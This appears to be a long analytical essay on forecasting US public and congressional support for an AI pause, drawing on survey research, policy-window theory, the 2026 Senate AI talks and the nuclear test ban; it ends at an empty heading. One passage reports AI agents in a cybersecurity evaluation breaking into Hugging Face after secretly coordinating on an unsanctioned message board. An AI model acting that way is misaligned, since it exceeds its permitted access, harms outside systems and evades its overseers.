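Kuran's theory was in print by April 1989, but the revolutions of that autumn still came as a surprise. The theory is hard to use for forecasting, as one passage in the paper shows. It cites the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that terribly inefficient regimes survive indefinitely if their ruling elites stay united, with Albania and North Korea as the examples. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's are still in charge. Someone who predicts that hidden support for a pause will suddenly surface is relying on a theory whose author thinks such breakthroughs can rarely be foreseen.

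### What people hide from pollsters

People in a democracy have fewer reasons to hide their views, since they vote in secret and can usually criticise the government without risking prison, but some topics are still embarrassing. Researchers use list experiments to measure how much people hold back. They divide respondents at random into two groups and ask each group how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list contains an extra, sensitive statement. If that group agrees with 2.3 statements on average and the other with 2.0, about 30% of people must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had to admit it. The difference between that 30% and the share who agree when asked directly shows how much people are hiding.

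Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, gathered 264 such comparisons on topics where researchers had expected people to misreport. The differences were usually below 10 points. When asked ordinary questions, people under-reported vote buying by about 8 points on average, but there was no clear sign that people hid racial or religious prejudice. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average, the largest average error reported for any topic. Across all topics where researchers expected under-reporting, the average shortfall was only about 4 points.

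List experiments are imprecise. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* calculates that one with 1,000 respondents gives a better estimate than an ordinary question only if the ordinary question's bias is above 5.6 points. List experiments can also miss false answers that cancel out in the average, as would happen if some Democrats pretended to favour a policy and a similar number of Republicans pretended to oppose it.

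Blair and colleagues also set out four conditions that must all hold before someone gives a false answer. Respondents must have somebody in mind whose opinion matters to them, think that this person could learn their answer, believe they know which answer the person wants, and expect to suffer in some way for giving a different one. A voter filling in an anonymous online survey about AI will rarely meet all four conditions, but an engineer whose employer is training the next model might meet them if the employer ran the survey.

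### What people get wrong about each other

People may feel safe telling a pollster about a view that they don't bring up in conversation. They then underestimate how many others share it. The difference between how many people hold a view and how many are believed to hold it is called a perception gap. It can discourage people from acting even when nobody lies about what they think.

The clearest example comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When asked how many in their group had agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low, even though a typical participant knew half the others.

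The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end of the session, each man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16% against 6%) and to have had an interview (6% against 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

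In a national survey, 82% of men supported women's right to work when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80%, so the men were not hiding their views from the researchers. But they didn't know how many other men agreed, and the gaps between perceived and actual support were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the result but found a very different pattern for questions about the effects of women's work on the family. A perception gap on a general principle may therefore not extend to the consequences people worry about.

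Climate policy shows that such gaps also occur in democracies with plenty of published polls. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked about 6,000 Americans to estimate national support for measures such as a carbon tax. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, but the average guesses were between 37% and 43%. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, while the average guess was that 43% would.

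This is partly because people with no idea tend to guess a number near the middle, which makes any very large majority look underestimated. But uncertainty alone would not lead people to guess below 50%, so many of them must have thought they were in a minority.

Politicians make similar mistakes about their voters. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys of 3,765 American politicians and found that in 2014 state-level politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans overestimated it more. One likely reason is that conservative citizens contacted them more. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff also made large errors. About nine in ten underestimated support for background checks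 on gun buyers in their own state or district.

Kalla and Porter (2021) tried to correct politicians' misperceptions of public opinion and failed. They offered 2,346 state legislators a free summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did judged that opinion no more accurately afterwards. A misperception can therefore last for years, and a legislator who wrongly believes that voters oppose a bill will vote much like one whose voters do oppose it.

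### Looking for hidden support for a pause

There seems to be no published list experiment on a pause, so any estimate of what voters hide has to come from other topics. In the September Quinnipiac poll, a pause was the first choice of 30% of respondents. If people under-reported their support by 4 points, the average for those other topics, the true figure would be 34%. Even a 10-point error would raise it only to 40%. Researchers also chose those topics because they expected people to lie about them, and they had less reason to expect that about AI. Hidden support is therefore very unlikely to make a pause most people's first choice.

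A perception gap is more plausible. Most people who support a pause when asked a yes-or-no question may well think they are in a minority, as supporters of climate policy do. Correcting that belief might bring more people to meetings or marches. It would probably help less than correcting a similar belief did in Riyadh, because a Saudi husband could act on his opinion immediately, while a supporter of a pause can only press Congress to act.

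Legislators have stronger reasons than voters to hide their views, because their votes are public and party leaders and donors notice them. Senator Cruz, for example, championed a bar on state AI laws but voted against it in July 2025, so his recorded vote did not match his preference. Some politicians also seem willing to speak when asked. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Most had presumably said little about the subject before, though perhaps because they had never thought about it. Binding rules are also a much milder demand than a pause.

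Private assurances are weaker evidence. An official who tells a campaigner "I agree with you, but my hands are tied" may mean it, but saying so also ends the meeting pleasantly and commits the official to nothing. The social pressure in that room comes from the campaigner, so the private remark, rather than the public silence, could be the false one. Kuran's test is what the official would do in a secret ballot, and a conversation with a lobbyist lacks that secrecy.

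The argument that people hide their concern fits employees of AI companies best. They know who would object, their employer could often find out, and they could lose a great deal of money. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names. In September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees openly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, so speaking had evidently become easier for at least some of them.

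It doesn't follow that most of their colleagues secretly want a pause. People can worry about AI and still think stopping would make things worse, for instance by leaving development to less careful companies. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. At least 38% gave a 10% or higher chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the researchers disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity. Most were not company staff, and the survey is three years old, but they had little reason to hide their views in it.

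### Why the polls may overstate support

Polls could also overstate support, and for AI this is at least as likely, since respondents can say yes to a pause without giving anything up. Blair and colleagues' definition of a hidden view assumes that each person has a real view that the survey can miss. Many people know too little about AI policy to have one, and may give an opinion on a pause only because a pollster asked. A campaign against the policy could change that opinion as quickly as it formed.

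Social pressure may also lead people to overstate their support for caution. "Until safety is proven" sounds responsible, and few people want to tell an interviewer that they would take chances with public safety. Across all the topics where researchers expected over-reporting, ordinary questions overstated the true figure by an average of 12 points. An error of that size would reduce the 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill to 56%, a much smaller majority.

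People exaggerate what they do as well as what they think. American surveys have long overstated how many people vote, by 10 to 15 points in the earliest national election studies, though bad memory explains some of the gap. A voter's promise to choose candidates by their position on AI deserves at least as much doubt. Support also shrank when people had to do more than sign up or answer a question, at PauseAI UK's November march and in the state ballots on background checks.

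Campaigners are badly placed to notice any of this, because they spend their time with people who agree with them, and the people who come up to them after a talk are not a random sample. A committed minority can also overestimate support, imagining that everyone else is nearly convinced.

### What would count against a claim of hidden support

Silence is not evidence of hidden support. Suppose, using invented figures, that most legislators stay quiet about a pause in 95% of the cases where few of them privately favour it, and in 90% of the cases where many do. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which makes hidden support very slightly less likely. Anyone who claims that low public support hides high private support therefore needs to name an observation that would prove them wrong. The table suggests such observations for different versions of this claim.

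| Claim about a pause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters hide their support from pollsters | Support is clearly higher in a list experiment, or online than with a live interviewer | The results differ by only a few points |
| Voters support it but think they are in a minority | Guesses are far below the polls, and people who learn the true figure write to legislators more often | Guesses are about right, or learning the figure changes nothing |
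| Legislators agree but fear the consequences | Members back it once they are retiring or their party leaders drop their objections | Members with little left to lose are as silent as the rest |
| Company employees hide their support | Support is much higher in anonymous surveys than in signed letters, and many people speak out after leaving | Anonymous surveys show little support, and most former employees oppose a pause |

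A single failed test would not be conclusive, because people can have more than one reason to stay silent. Former employees, for example, may still own shares in their old company. But a claim of hidden support should lose credibility each time speaking up becomes less risky and few people do it. If its defenders respond to every such result by saying that people must be more afraid than they thought, the claim is no longer useful for forecasting.

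Congress now offers a small test of this kind. Members who are retiring, or who lost their seats in November, can still cosponsor bills until 3 January 2027 and no longer have to face voters or party leaders. If many of their colleagues privately favoured the Sanders–Casar bill, some of these departing members should be willing to cosponsor it. An unchanged list of cosponsors would be only mild evidence against hidden support in Congress, because several of them will be looking for work, perhaps with companies that oppose the bill. A dozen new cosponsors from both parties would be much stronger evidence of hidden support.

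## Estimating how fast attention and support can change

A forecast to 2030 has to allow for support that doesn't exist yet, as well as existing support that is hidden. Research on the pace of politics suggests that policy usually stays much the same for years and occasionally changes within months. The fast changes often follow an alarming event, but many alarming events don't lead to any change in the law. The alarm over AI in September 2026 had produced no federal safety law by early December.

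### Kingdon's policy windows

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who wanted to know why Congress suddenly takes up an idea it has ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, each with its own people and timing.

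A condition becomes a problem when officials decide they should do something about it, perhaps because a statistic worsens or an accident makes the news. Meanwhile, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices write proposals and criticise each other's, whether or not anyone else is paying attention. Politics changes with elections, new officeholders, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Somebody then has to attach a proposal to the problem and get it to politicians while they are still interested.

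Advocates may not have long to act, because policy windows close when people feel they have dealt with the problem, when the news moves on, when a sympathetic official leaves, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Drafting a proposal can take years, so it has to be ready before the window opens. Kingdon found that an idea was more likely to survive among specialists if they thought it would work, if it fitted their values, and if politicians could accept its cost. Advocates also have to make the idea familiar through speeches, hearings and bills they know will fail, so a bill that dies in committee may still have been useful.

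Advocates of federal money for public transport presented much the same proposal first as a solution to congestion, then to pollution, then to fuel shortages. Advocates of an AI pause could likewise present it as a response to hacking, unemployment or extinction, all of which worry people. But if hacking creates an opportunity to legislate, lawmakers could also use it to pass a cybersecurity law, which fits the problem more closely and costs AI companies much less.

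### How fast policy and opinion move

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking through decades of news coverage and congressional hearings. They found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. A small circle of officials, companies and friendly members of Congress ran American nuclear policy until critics got courts, other congressional committees and state regulators to hear their objections. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but none for about three decades after 1978. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also contributed heavily to the decline. Orders had already stopped by March 1979, when the best-known American nuclear accident happened at Three Mile Island.

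Baumgartner and Jones later found a similar pattern in the federal budget. In most years spending on a given purpose barely changes, but very large changes happen far more often than they would if yearly changes followed a bell curve. A policy forecast based on the average yearly change will therefore be slightly too high in most years and much too low in a few.

Public opinion usually changes more slowly than attention. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Page and Shapiro examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice in the same words between 1935 and 1990. Answers to 58% of them did not change significantly, and nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points. Pollsters tend to repeat a question when they expect the answers to change, so opinion on the average issue is probably even steadier. Some of the biggest changes took a generation. The share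 of white Americans who thought Black and white children should attend the same schools rose from 32% in 1942 to 90% in 1982, or about 1.5 points a year.

At that rate, the 30% of Americans who wanted a pause as their first choice in September 2026 would become about 36% by the end of 2030. Reaching a majority by then would take a rise of nearly 5 points a year. Page and Shapiro found faster movement on foreign policy, where wars and crises gave people new information, and AI may be more like a foreign crisis than like school integration. Even so, anyone who forecasts that most people will prefer a pause by 2030 needs a reason to expect opinion to move about three times as fast as it did on school integration.

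Attention can move much faster than opinion, as AI's rise in Navigator's surveys showed. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that such surges usually fade. People discover a problem, become alarmed and assume that someone can fix it quickly. They then learn that fixing it would require sacrifices, often because many of them benefit from its cause, and a newer problem replaces it in the news. But institutions created during a surge tend to survive it, so a short period of attention can be enough if a law passes during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, set up less than two years before Downs wrote, still exists.

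Downs expected attention to fade when most people don't suffer from the problem and the subject has stopped being exciting. Most people have not yet suffered much from advanced AI, but the subject is still exciting because companies keep releasing more capable systems and disclosing new incidents. Interest in AI may therefore last longer than interest in pollution did.

Success can also reduce support. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared government spending with surveys asking whether it should go up or down. When spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further, most clearly on defence. For example, Gallup found that 51% of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence in early 1981, around the start of President Reagan's military build-up, and 16% thought so by late 1982.

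If AI rules work the same way, a mild federal law would reduce demand for a strict one, and the majority behind a pause would shrink soon after it began. This wouldn't necessarily lead to repeal, since people who stop asking for more regulation may be content with what exists.

### Why many trigger events lead to no law

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. These events often got Congress to pay attention, but whether policy changed depended a great deal on who was already organised around the problem.

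The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska on 24 March 1989. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability since the 1970s and was stuck largely on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. George Mitchell, who had become Senate majority leader that January, opposed overriding them. The Oil Pollution Act let states keep their stricter rules. It passed its final votes in both chambers with no votes against and became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. Congress moved faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, putting airport security under federal control ten weeks later. *Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) discusses that case.

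Hurricanes have done far more damage than oil spills, but Birkland found that they led to much less debate about preventing the next disaster. Few groups campaign for stronger building rules between storms, so Congress mostly votes for relief money. Many organised groups responded to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they drew opposite lessons. Critics of nuclear power saw a near catastrophe, while the industry pointed out that the reactor's containment had held. Regulators tightened safety rules, but that November the House rejected a moratorium on permits for new plants. That vote is about the closest American precedent for a vote on a pause just after an accident.

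None of this gives a base rate for trigger events. Calculating one would require a list of alarms that included the forgotten ones, and nobody keeps such a list.

### Signs to check in advance

The statement "a window may open" is true of every proposal, including the ones that fail, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio of 1. To be useful, it needs signs that someone can check in advance.

The easiest sign to check is a published text that a committee could vote on. A sponsor with power over the agenda, in practice a party leader or the chair of the right committee, is also visible in advance. An organised constituency is harder to judge. People who worry about the problem count only if some group with staff and members would press for this particular answer to it. The remaining sign is a weak or divided opposition. It matters who the opponents are, because a single opponent who controls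 the timetable can be enough to stop a bill.

Oil-spill liability did well on all four in the spring of 1989. Congress had old drafts to work from, the majority leader cared about the issue, environmental groups were well organised, and the oil industry was in no position to fight. The background-check amendment after Sandy Hook had the first two, but its opponents were neither weak nor divided.

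Researchers have not measured a combined likelihood ratio for these signs. The nearest figures are Thomas and Grofman's for bills whose sponsor chairs the committee. The signs are more useful for ruling claims out. If a proposal has none of them, its advocates have given no reason to think a window would help it more than it would help any other bill.

### From the July break-in to the September talks

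Congress had two warnings about AI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The Senate did not act quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) due before the August recess so that he could concentrate on child safety.

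The second alarm came from inside the companies. In the week of 7 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. People who knew about the Senate's talks said his resignation was a large part of the motive for a new bipartisan bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack.

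OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) uses Kingdon's term "policy window" to mean the time before AI becomes too capable for existing institutions to govern. Kingdon's window closes when politicians lose interest or find another priority, which may happen much sooner. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

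Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the new Senate bill, and they were about as strong a group of negotiators as it could have had. On 10 September, Gold expected them to introduce it as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Thune on rules for the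 most advanced models: "Guardrails there make sense to me."

The talks ran into trouble almost at once. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, raised concerns publicly on 9 September. Two days later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. The negotiators also had not agreed on how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests.

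### S. 2938 and the stall

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without taking part in the testing. On 15 September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They cited the recent hacking by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

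Republican leaders gave several reasons for not acting. Senator John Barrasso, who counts votes for the party, pointed to the short calendar and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida listed unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" House Speaker Mike Johnson objected on substance, saying that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

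*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut" by 16 September. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to seek unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring a company-controlled "kill switch". He thought anything broader was impossible before the election and probably after it.

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement and blamed it for the stall. Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would create a safety board with enforceable standards and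 access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Published text in mid-September | Power over the Senate's agenda | Position at the end of September |
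|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | No | Majority leader and committee chair | Talks at a standstill |
| S. 2938, testing by the Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Yes, for a year | Little | Waiting for a vote |
| AI Safety Board | Warner and Schatz (D) | No, first offered on 29 September | Little | Blocked by Cruz |

The only senators with a bill text could not schedule a vote on it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had gained attention and the politics were partly favourable, but nobody joined them to a finished proposal. In California, by contrast, the legislature had already passed two bills on independent safety assessments and AI auditors when Coxon resigned, and Governor Newsom signed both that same week. He might well have signed them anyway, so they don't prove that the alarm mattered, but they were already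 on his desk and could not miss the policy window for lack of drafting.

The opposition was unusual because companies that normally resist regulation were asking for it, at least in general terms, and Republicans disagreed among themselves. These divisions didn't weaken the opposition much, because the remaining opponents included the president and the Speaker, either of whom could make a Senate bill pointless.

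AI was still rising in Navigator's surveys when the talks broke down, so fading attention can't explain the stall. The White House may have relieved some of the pressure when the president and technology executives signed a voluntary safety pledge on 29 September, which left legislation for later. People may treat such a pledge as the solution, a risk Kingdon would recognise.

Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Solender makes a similar point about the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022 after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Both may be right that big laws need a crisis, but the crisis of September 2026 has not led to a law so far.

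### The delay until January

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, had said that if there was no catastrophe before the election, Congress should turn to AI in the post-election session, which has to end by 3 January 2027. But by November, after Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, Senate Democrats were mostly discussing the next Congress. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in which the Colorado Democrat complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan ready on the first day and suggested a select committee on AI. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set rules quickly.

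Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers, as Giella reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Although a candidate's plan is still far from a bill, competition over AI between two would-be leaders is a better sign than another letter from senators without power, because one of the two may soon control the Senate's timetable.

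Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a congressional committee on AI modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. The committee would give AI its own specialists and a permanent place on the agenda, but it could delay action if it spent its first year hiring staff. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that Schumer, as Senate majority leader in 2023, recognised the importance of AI and sought support from both parties. They think he wasted the opportunity by doing much of the work in private.

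They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects in one question and didn't have voters rank issues, so it probably overstates AI's importance. Even so, it is evidence that the September alarm had not passed. In early December the AI bills were sitting in committee, while one Republican and two Democrats in the House were starting a caucus on AI safety.

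Five months without a law is weak evidence about whether the next trigger event will produce one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster in July considered two rates equally likely, with alarms of this size producing a federal law within five months either 50% or 10% of the time. The forecaster's overall probability of a law was then 30%. The chance of seeing no law was 90% under the lower rate and 50% under the higher one. Since no law passed, the probability that the higher rate is right falls from 50% to about 36%, and the probability of a law within five months of the next similar alarm falls from 30% to about 24%. Even that drop may be premature, because the oil-spill law took 17 months.

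The reasons senators gave for the stall imply different forecasts for 2027. If Barrasso and Scott were right that lack of time was the obstacle, a written bill with an agreed testing body should get through committee in the first months of the new Congress. If the obstacle was disagreement over state laws and who runs the tests, more time will not remove it, and the new majority will have to give way on one of those issues or find a compromise. We would learn little about a pause from either outcome, because none of the three Senate proposals included one.

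## Testing the method on the nuclear test ban, 1954 to 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it seven weeks later by 80 votes to 19. The treaty is a good test of the method because it resembles the more ambitious AI proposals. It restricted a technology that governments considered vital to their security, and it needed the consent of both a rival and two-thirds of the Senate. But because it is a famous success, it can't be used to estimate how often such proposals succeed.

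The claim to test is that the Senate would approve a ban on some or all nuclear tests by the end of 1963. An observer could have judged it after the fallout scare of 1954, after the presidential election of 1956, and in the spring of 1963.

### Spring 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984), that spring's tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, one of whom died. India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, and over 100 British Labour MPs petitioned for one.

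In April, Gallup asked Americans whether the country should "call off the rest of the tests" or go ahead with them, and 71% said go ahead. The figure comes from Graham (1989), *The Politics of Failure*, which draws on 42 national and 18 state polls about testing. A year later, only 17% of Americans could correctly say what fallout was. There was no significant protest movement. America's 1946 tests had drawn opposition from a small veterans' group and a few dozen Socialists.

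The Senate had no treaty to consider. President Eisenhower had already turned down a moratorium proposed by a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and he confirmed his opposition to a ban in June after a study by several departments. A careful observer might have put the chance of a treaty by 1963 at 5% or less. That estimate would have been reasonable, but the Gallup result supported it less than it seemed to.

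### Whether the Soviet Union would stop too

Gallup had asked only about the United States stopping its tests. In 1955 and 1956 another polling organisation, the National Opinion Research Center, first asked whether American hydrogen bomb tests should continue. About 80% of respondents wanted them to continue and 15% wanted them to stop. The interviewers then asked the 80% whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop, and 62% of them, or about 50% of the whole sample, said yes. If the 15% who wanted the American tests to stop also favoured an agreement, as Graham assumes, total support was about 65%.

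The political scientist Eugene Rosi traced the test-ban polls in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1965. Graham credits Rosi with discovering that Americans treated a halt to testing by their own country alone and a joint halt as separate issues, but disputes Rosi's view that opinion was volatile. Mixing the two questions does make opinion look volatile. *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, plots both on one chart, where support falls from 64% in 1957 to 28% in 1958. Only the 1957 question said that Russia would stop too. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reports the last poll before the treaty talks.

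| Date | Question, in brief | Were the Soviets to stop too? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Call off the remaining tests or go ahead? | Not mentioned | 71% go ahead | Graham |
| 1955–56 | An agreement by all countries to stop? | Yes | About 65% in favour | Graham |
| April 1957 | Should the US stop if all other nations do? | Yes | 64% yes, 28% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
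| April 1958 | Should the US stop? | Not mentioned | 28% yes, 60% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| Late 1959 | Continue the moratorium with Russia? | Yes | 77% yes | Boyer, citing Rosi |
| September 1961 (Minnesota only) | Approve of the US testing again? | No, they had just resumed | 89% approve | Graham |
| July 1963 | A test-ban agreement with Russia? | Yes | 73% for, 17% against | Harris |
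| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the partial ban? | Yes | 61% yes, 18% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |

Replacing the invented table of 100 proposals with real cases would require choosing between these questions, because initial support for the test ban was low on one and high on the other. The joint question is clearly the right one for a treaty, but nobody seems to have asked it in the weeks after Bravo. A pollster measuring support for an AI pause today could likewise ask about a pause that China joins and one that it doesn't.

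### Late 1956

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, made testing an election issue. In April 1956 he proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Time's *The H-Bomb Argument* reported that he seemed at first to want America to act alone, but by the autumn was talking about a treaty based on mutual promises. Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided and insisted on inspection. Polls during the campaign found that majorities favored continued testing. In Minnesota, 17% of respondents said the tests were a major election issue for them personally. When pollsters asked people nationally to name the issues themselves, at most 5% mentioned testing.

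Eisenhower carried 41 of the 48 states, and most political reporters thought the proposal had cost Stevenson votes. The United States still had no mass movement against testing. A careful observer would have concluded that a test ban was a losing issue and left the estimate at about 5%.

This was the worst reading of the three. Less than two years later Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and from the autumn of 1958 all three nuclear powers observed a moratorium. The election was a poor measure of support for a ban, because voters were choosing a president and many people took Stevenson's proposal to mean that America would stop first. Outsiders also couldn't see what officials were discussing. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, the State Department had developed its own moratorium proposal in late August, while Eisenhower was campaigning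 against Stevenson's.

Graham gives several reasons for Eisenhower's change of policy. The administration's private polls showed support for a joint ban, and a 1957 test proved that designers could test weapons underground. Lewis Strauss, a powerful opponent of a ban, left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles increasingly favoured a ban, citing world opinion.

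### Petitions, marches and the moratorium

Organised pressure grew quickly after the election. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling got about 2,000 American scientists to sign a petition against testing, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations one signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. In May 1960 thousands attended its rally at Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 then marched to the United Nations. Protest was stronger abroad. An American disarmament official interviewed in ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recalled big demonstrations in 1958, "especially in England, less so in this country".

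The moratorium was popular. 77% wanted it continued, which is hard to reconcile with Graham's argument that Eisenhower and Kennedy both acted against majority opinion by observing it. In Minnesota in March 1960, 51% thought restarting American tests would be a poor idea and 28% thought it would be a good one. These results fit Graham's own distinction, since the Soviets were not testing either. By the summer of 1961 the talks had produced no treaty, and majorities again favoured testing.

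On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded about 50 bombs in the atmosphere within 60 days. The United States answered with underground tests. On 1 November a new group, Women Strike for Peace, held a one-day strike under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but notes that it came from the organisers and that Amy Swerdlow, the group's historian and a member, could not verify it. Even if the estimate is right, about 0.03% of Americans took part, less than a hundredth of the 3.5% that campaigners now cite.

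Public opinion then moved against the strikers. In November 1961 more Americans opposed resuming tests in the atmosphere than supported it, but by March 1962 at least 60% were in favour. In Iowa support rose from 55% to 61% between November and April. Kennedy restarted the tests that spring. A forecaster who took the strike as a sign that a ban was near would have been wrong about the next six months, and one who gave up on the ban in April 1962 would have missed the treaty signed the following year.

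### Spring 1963

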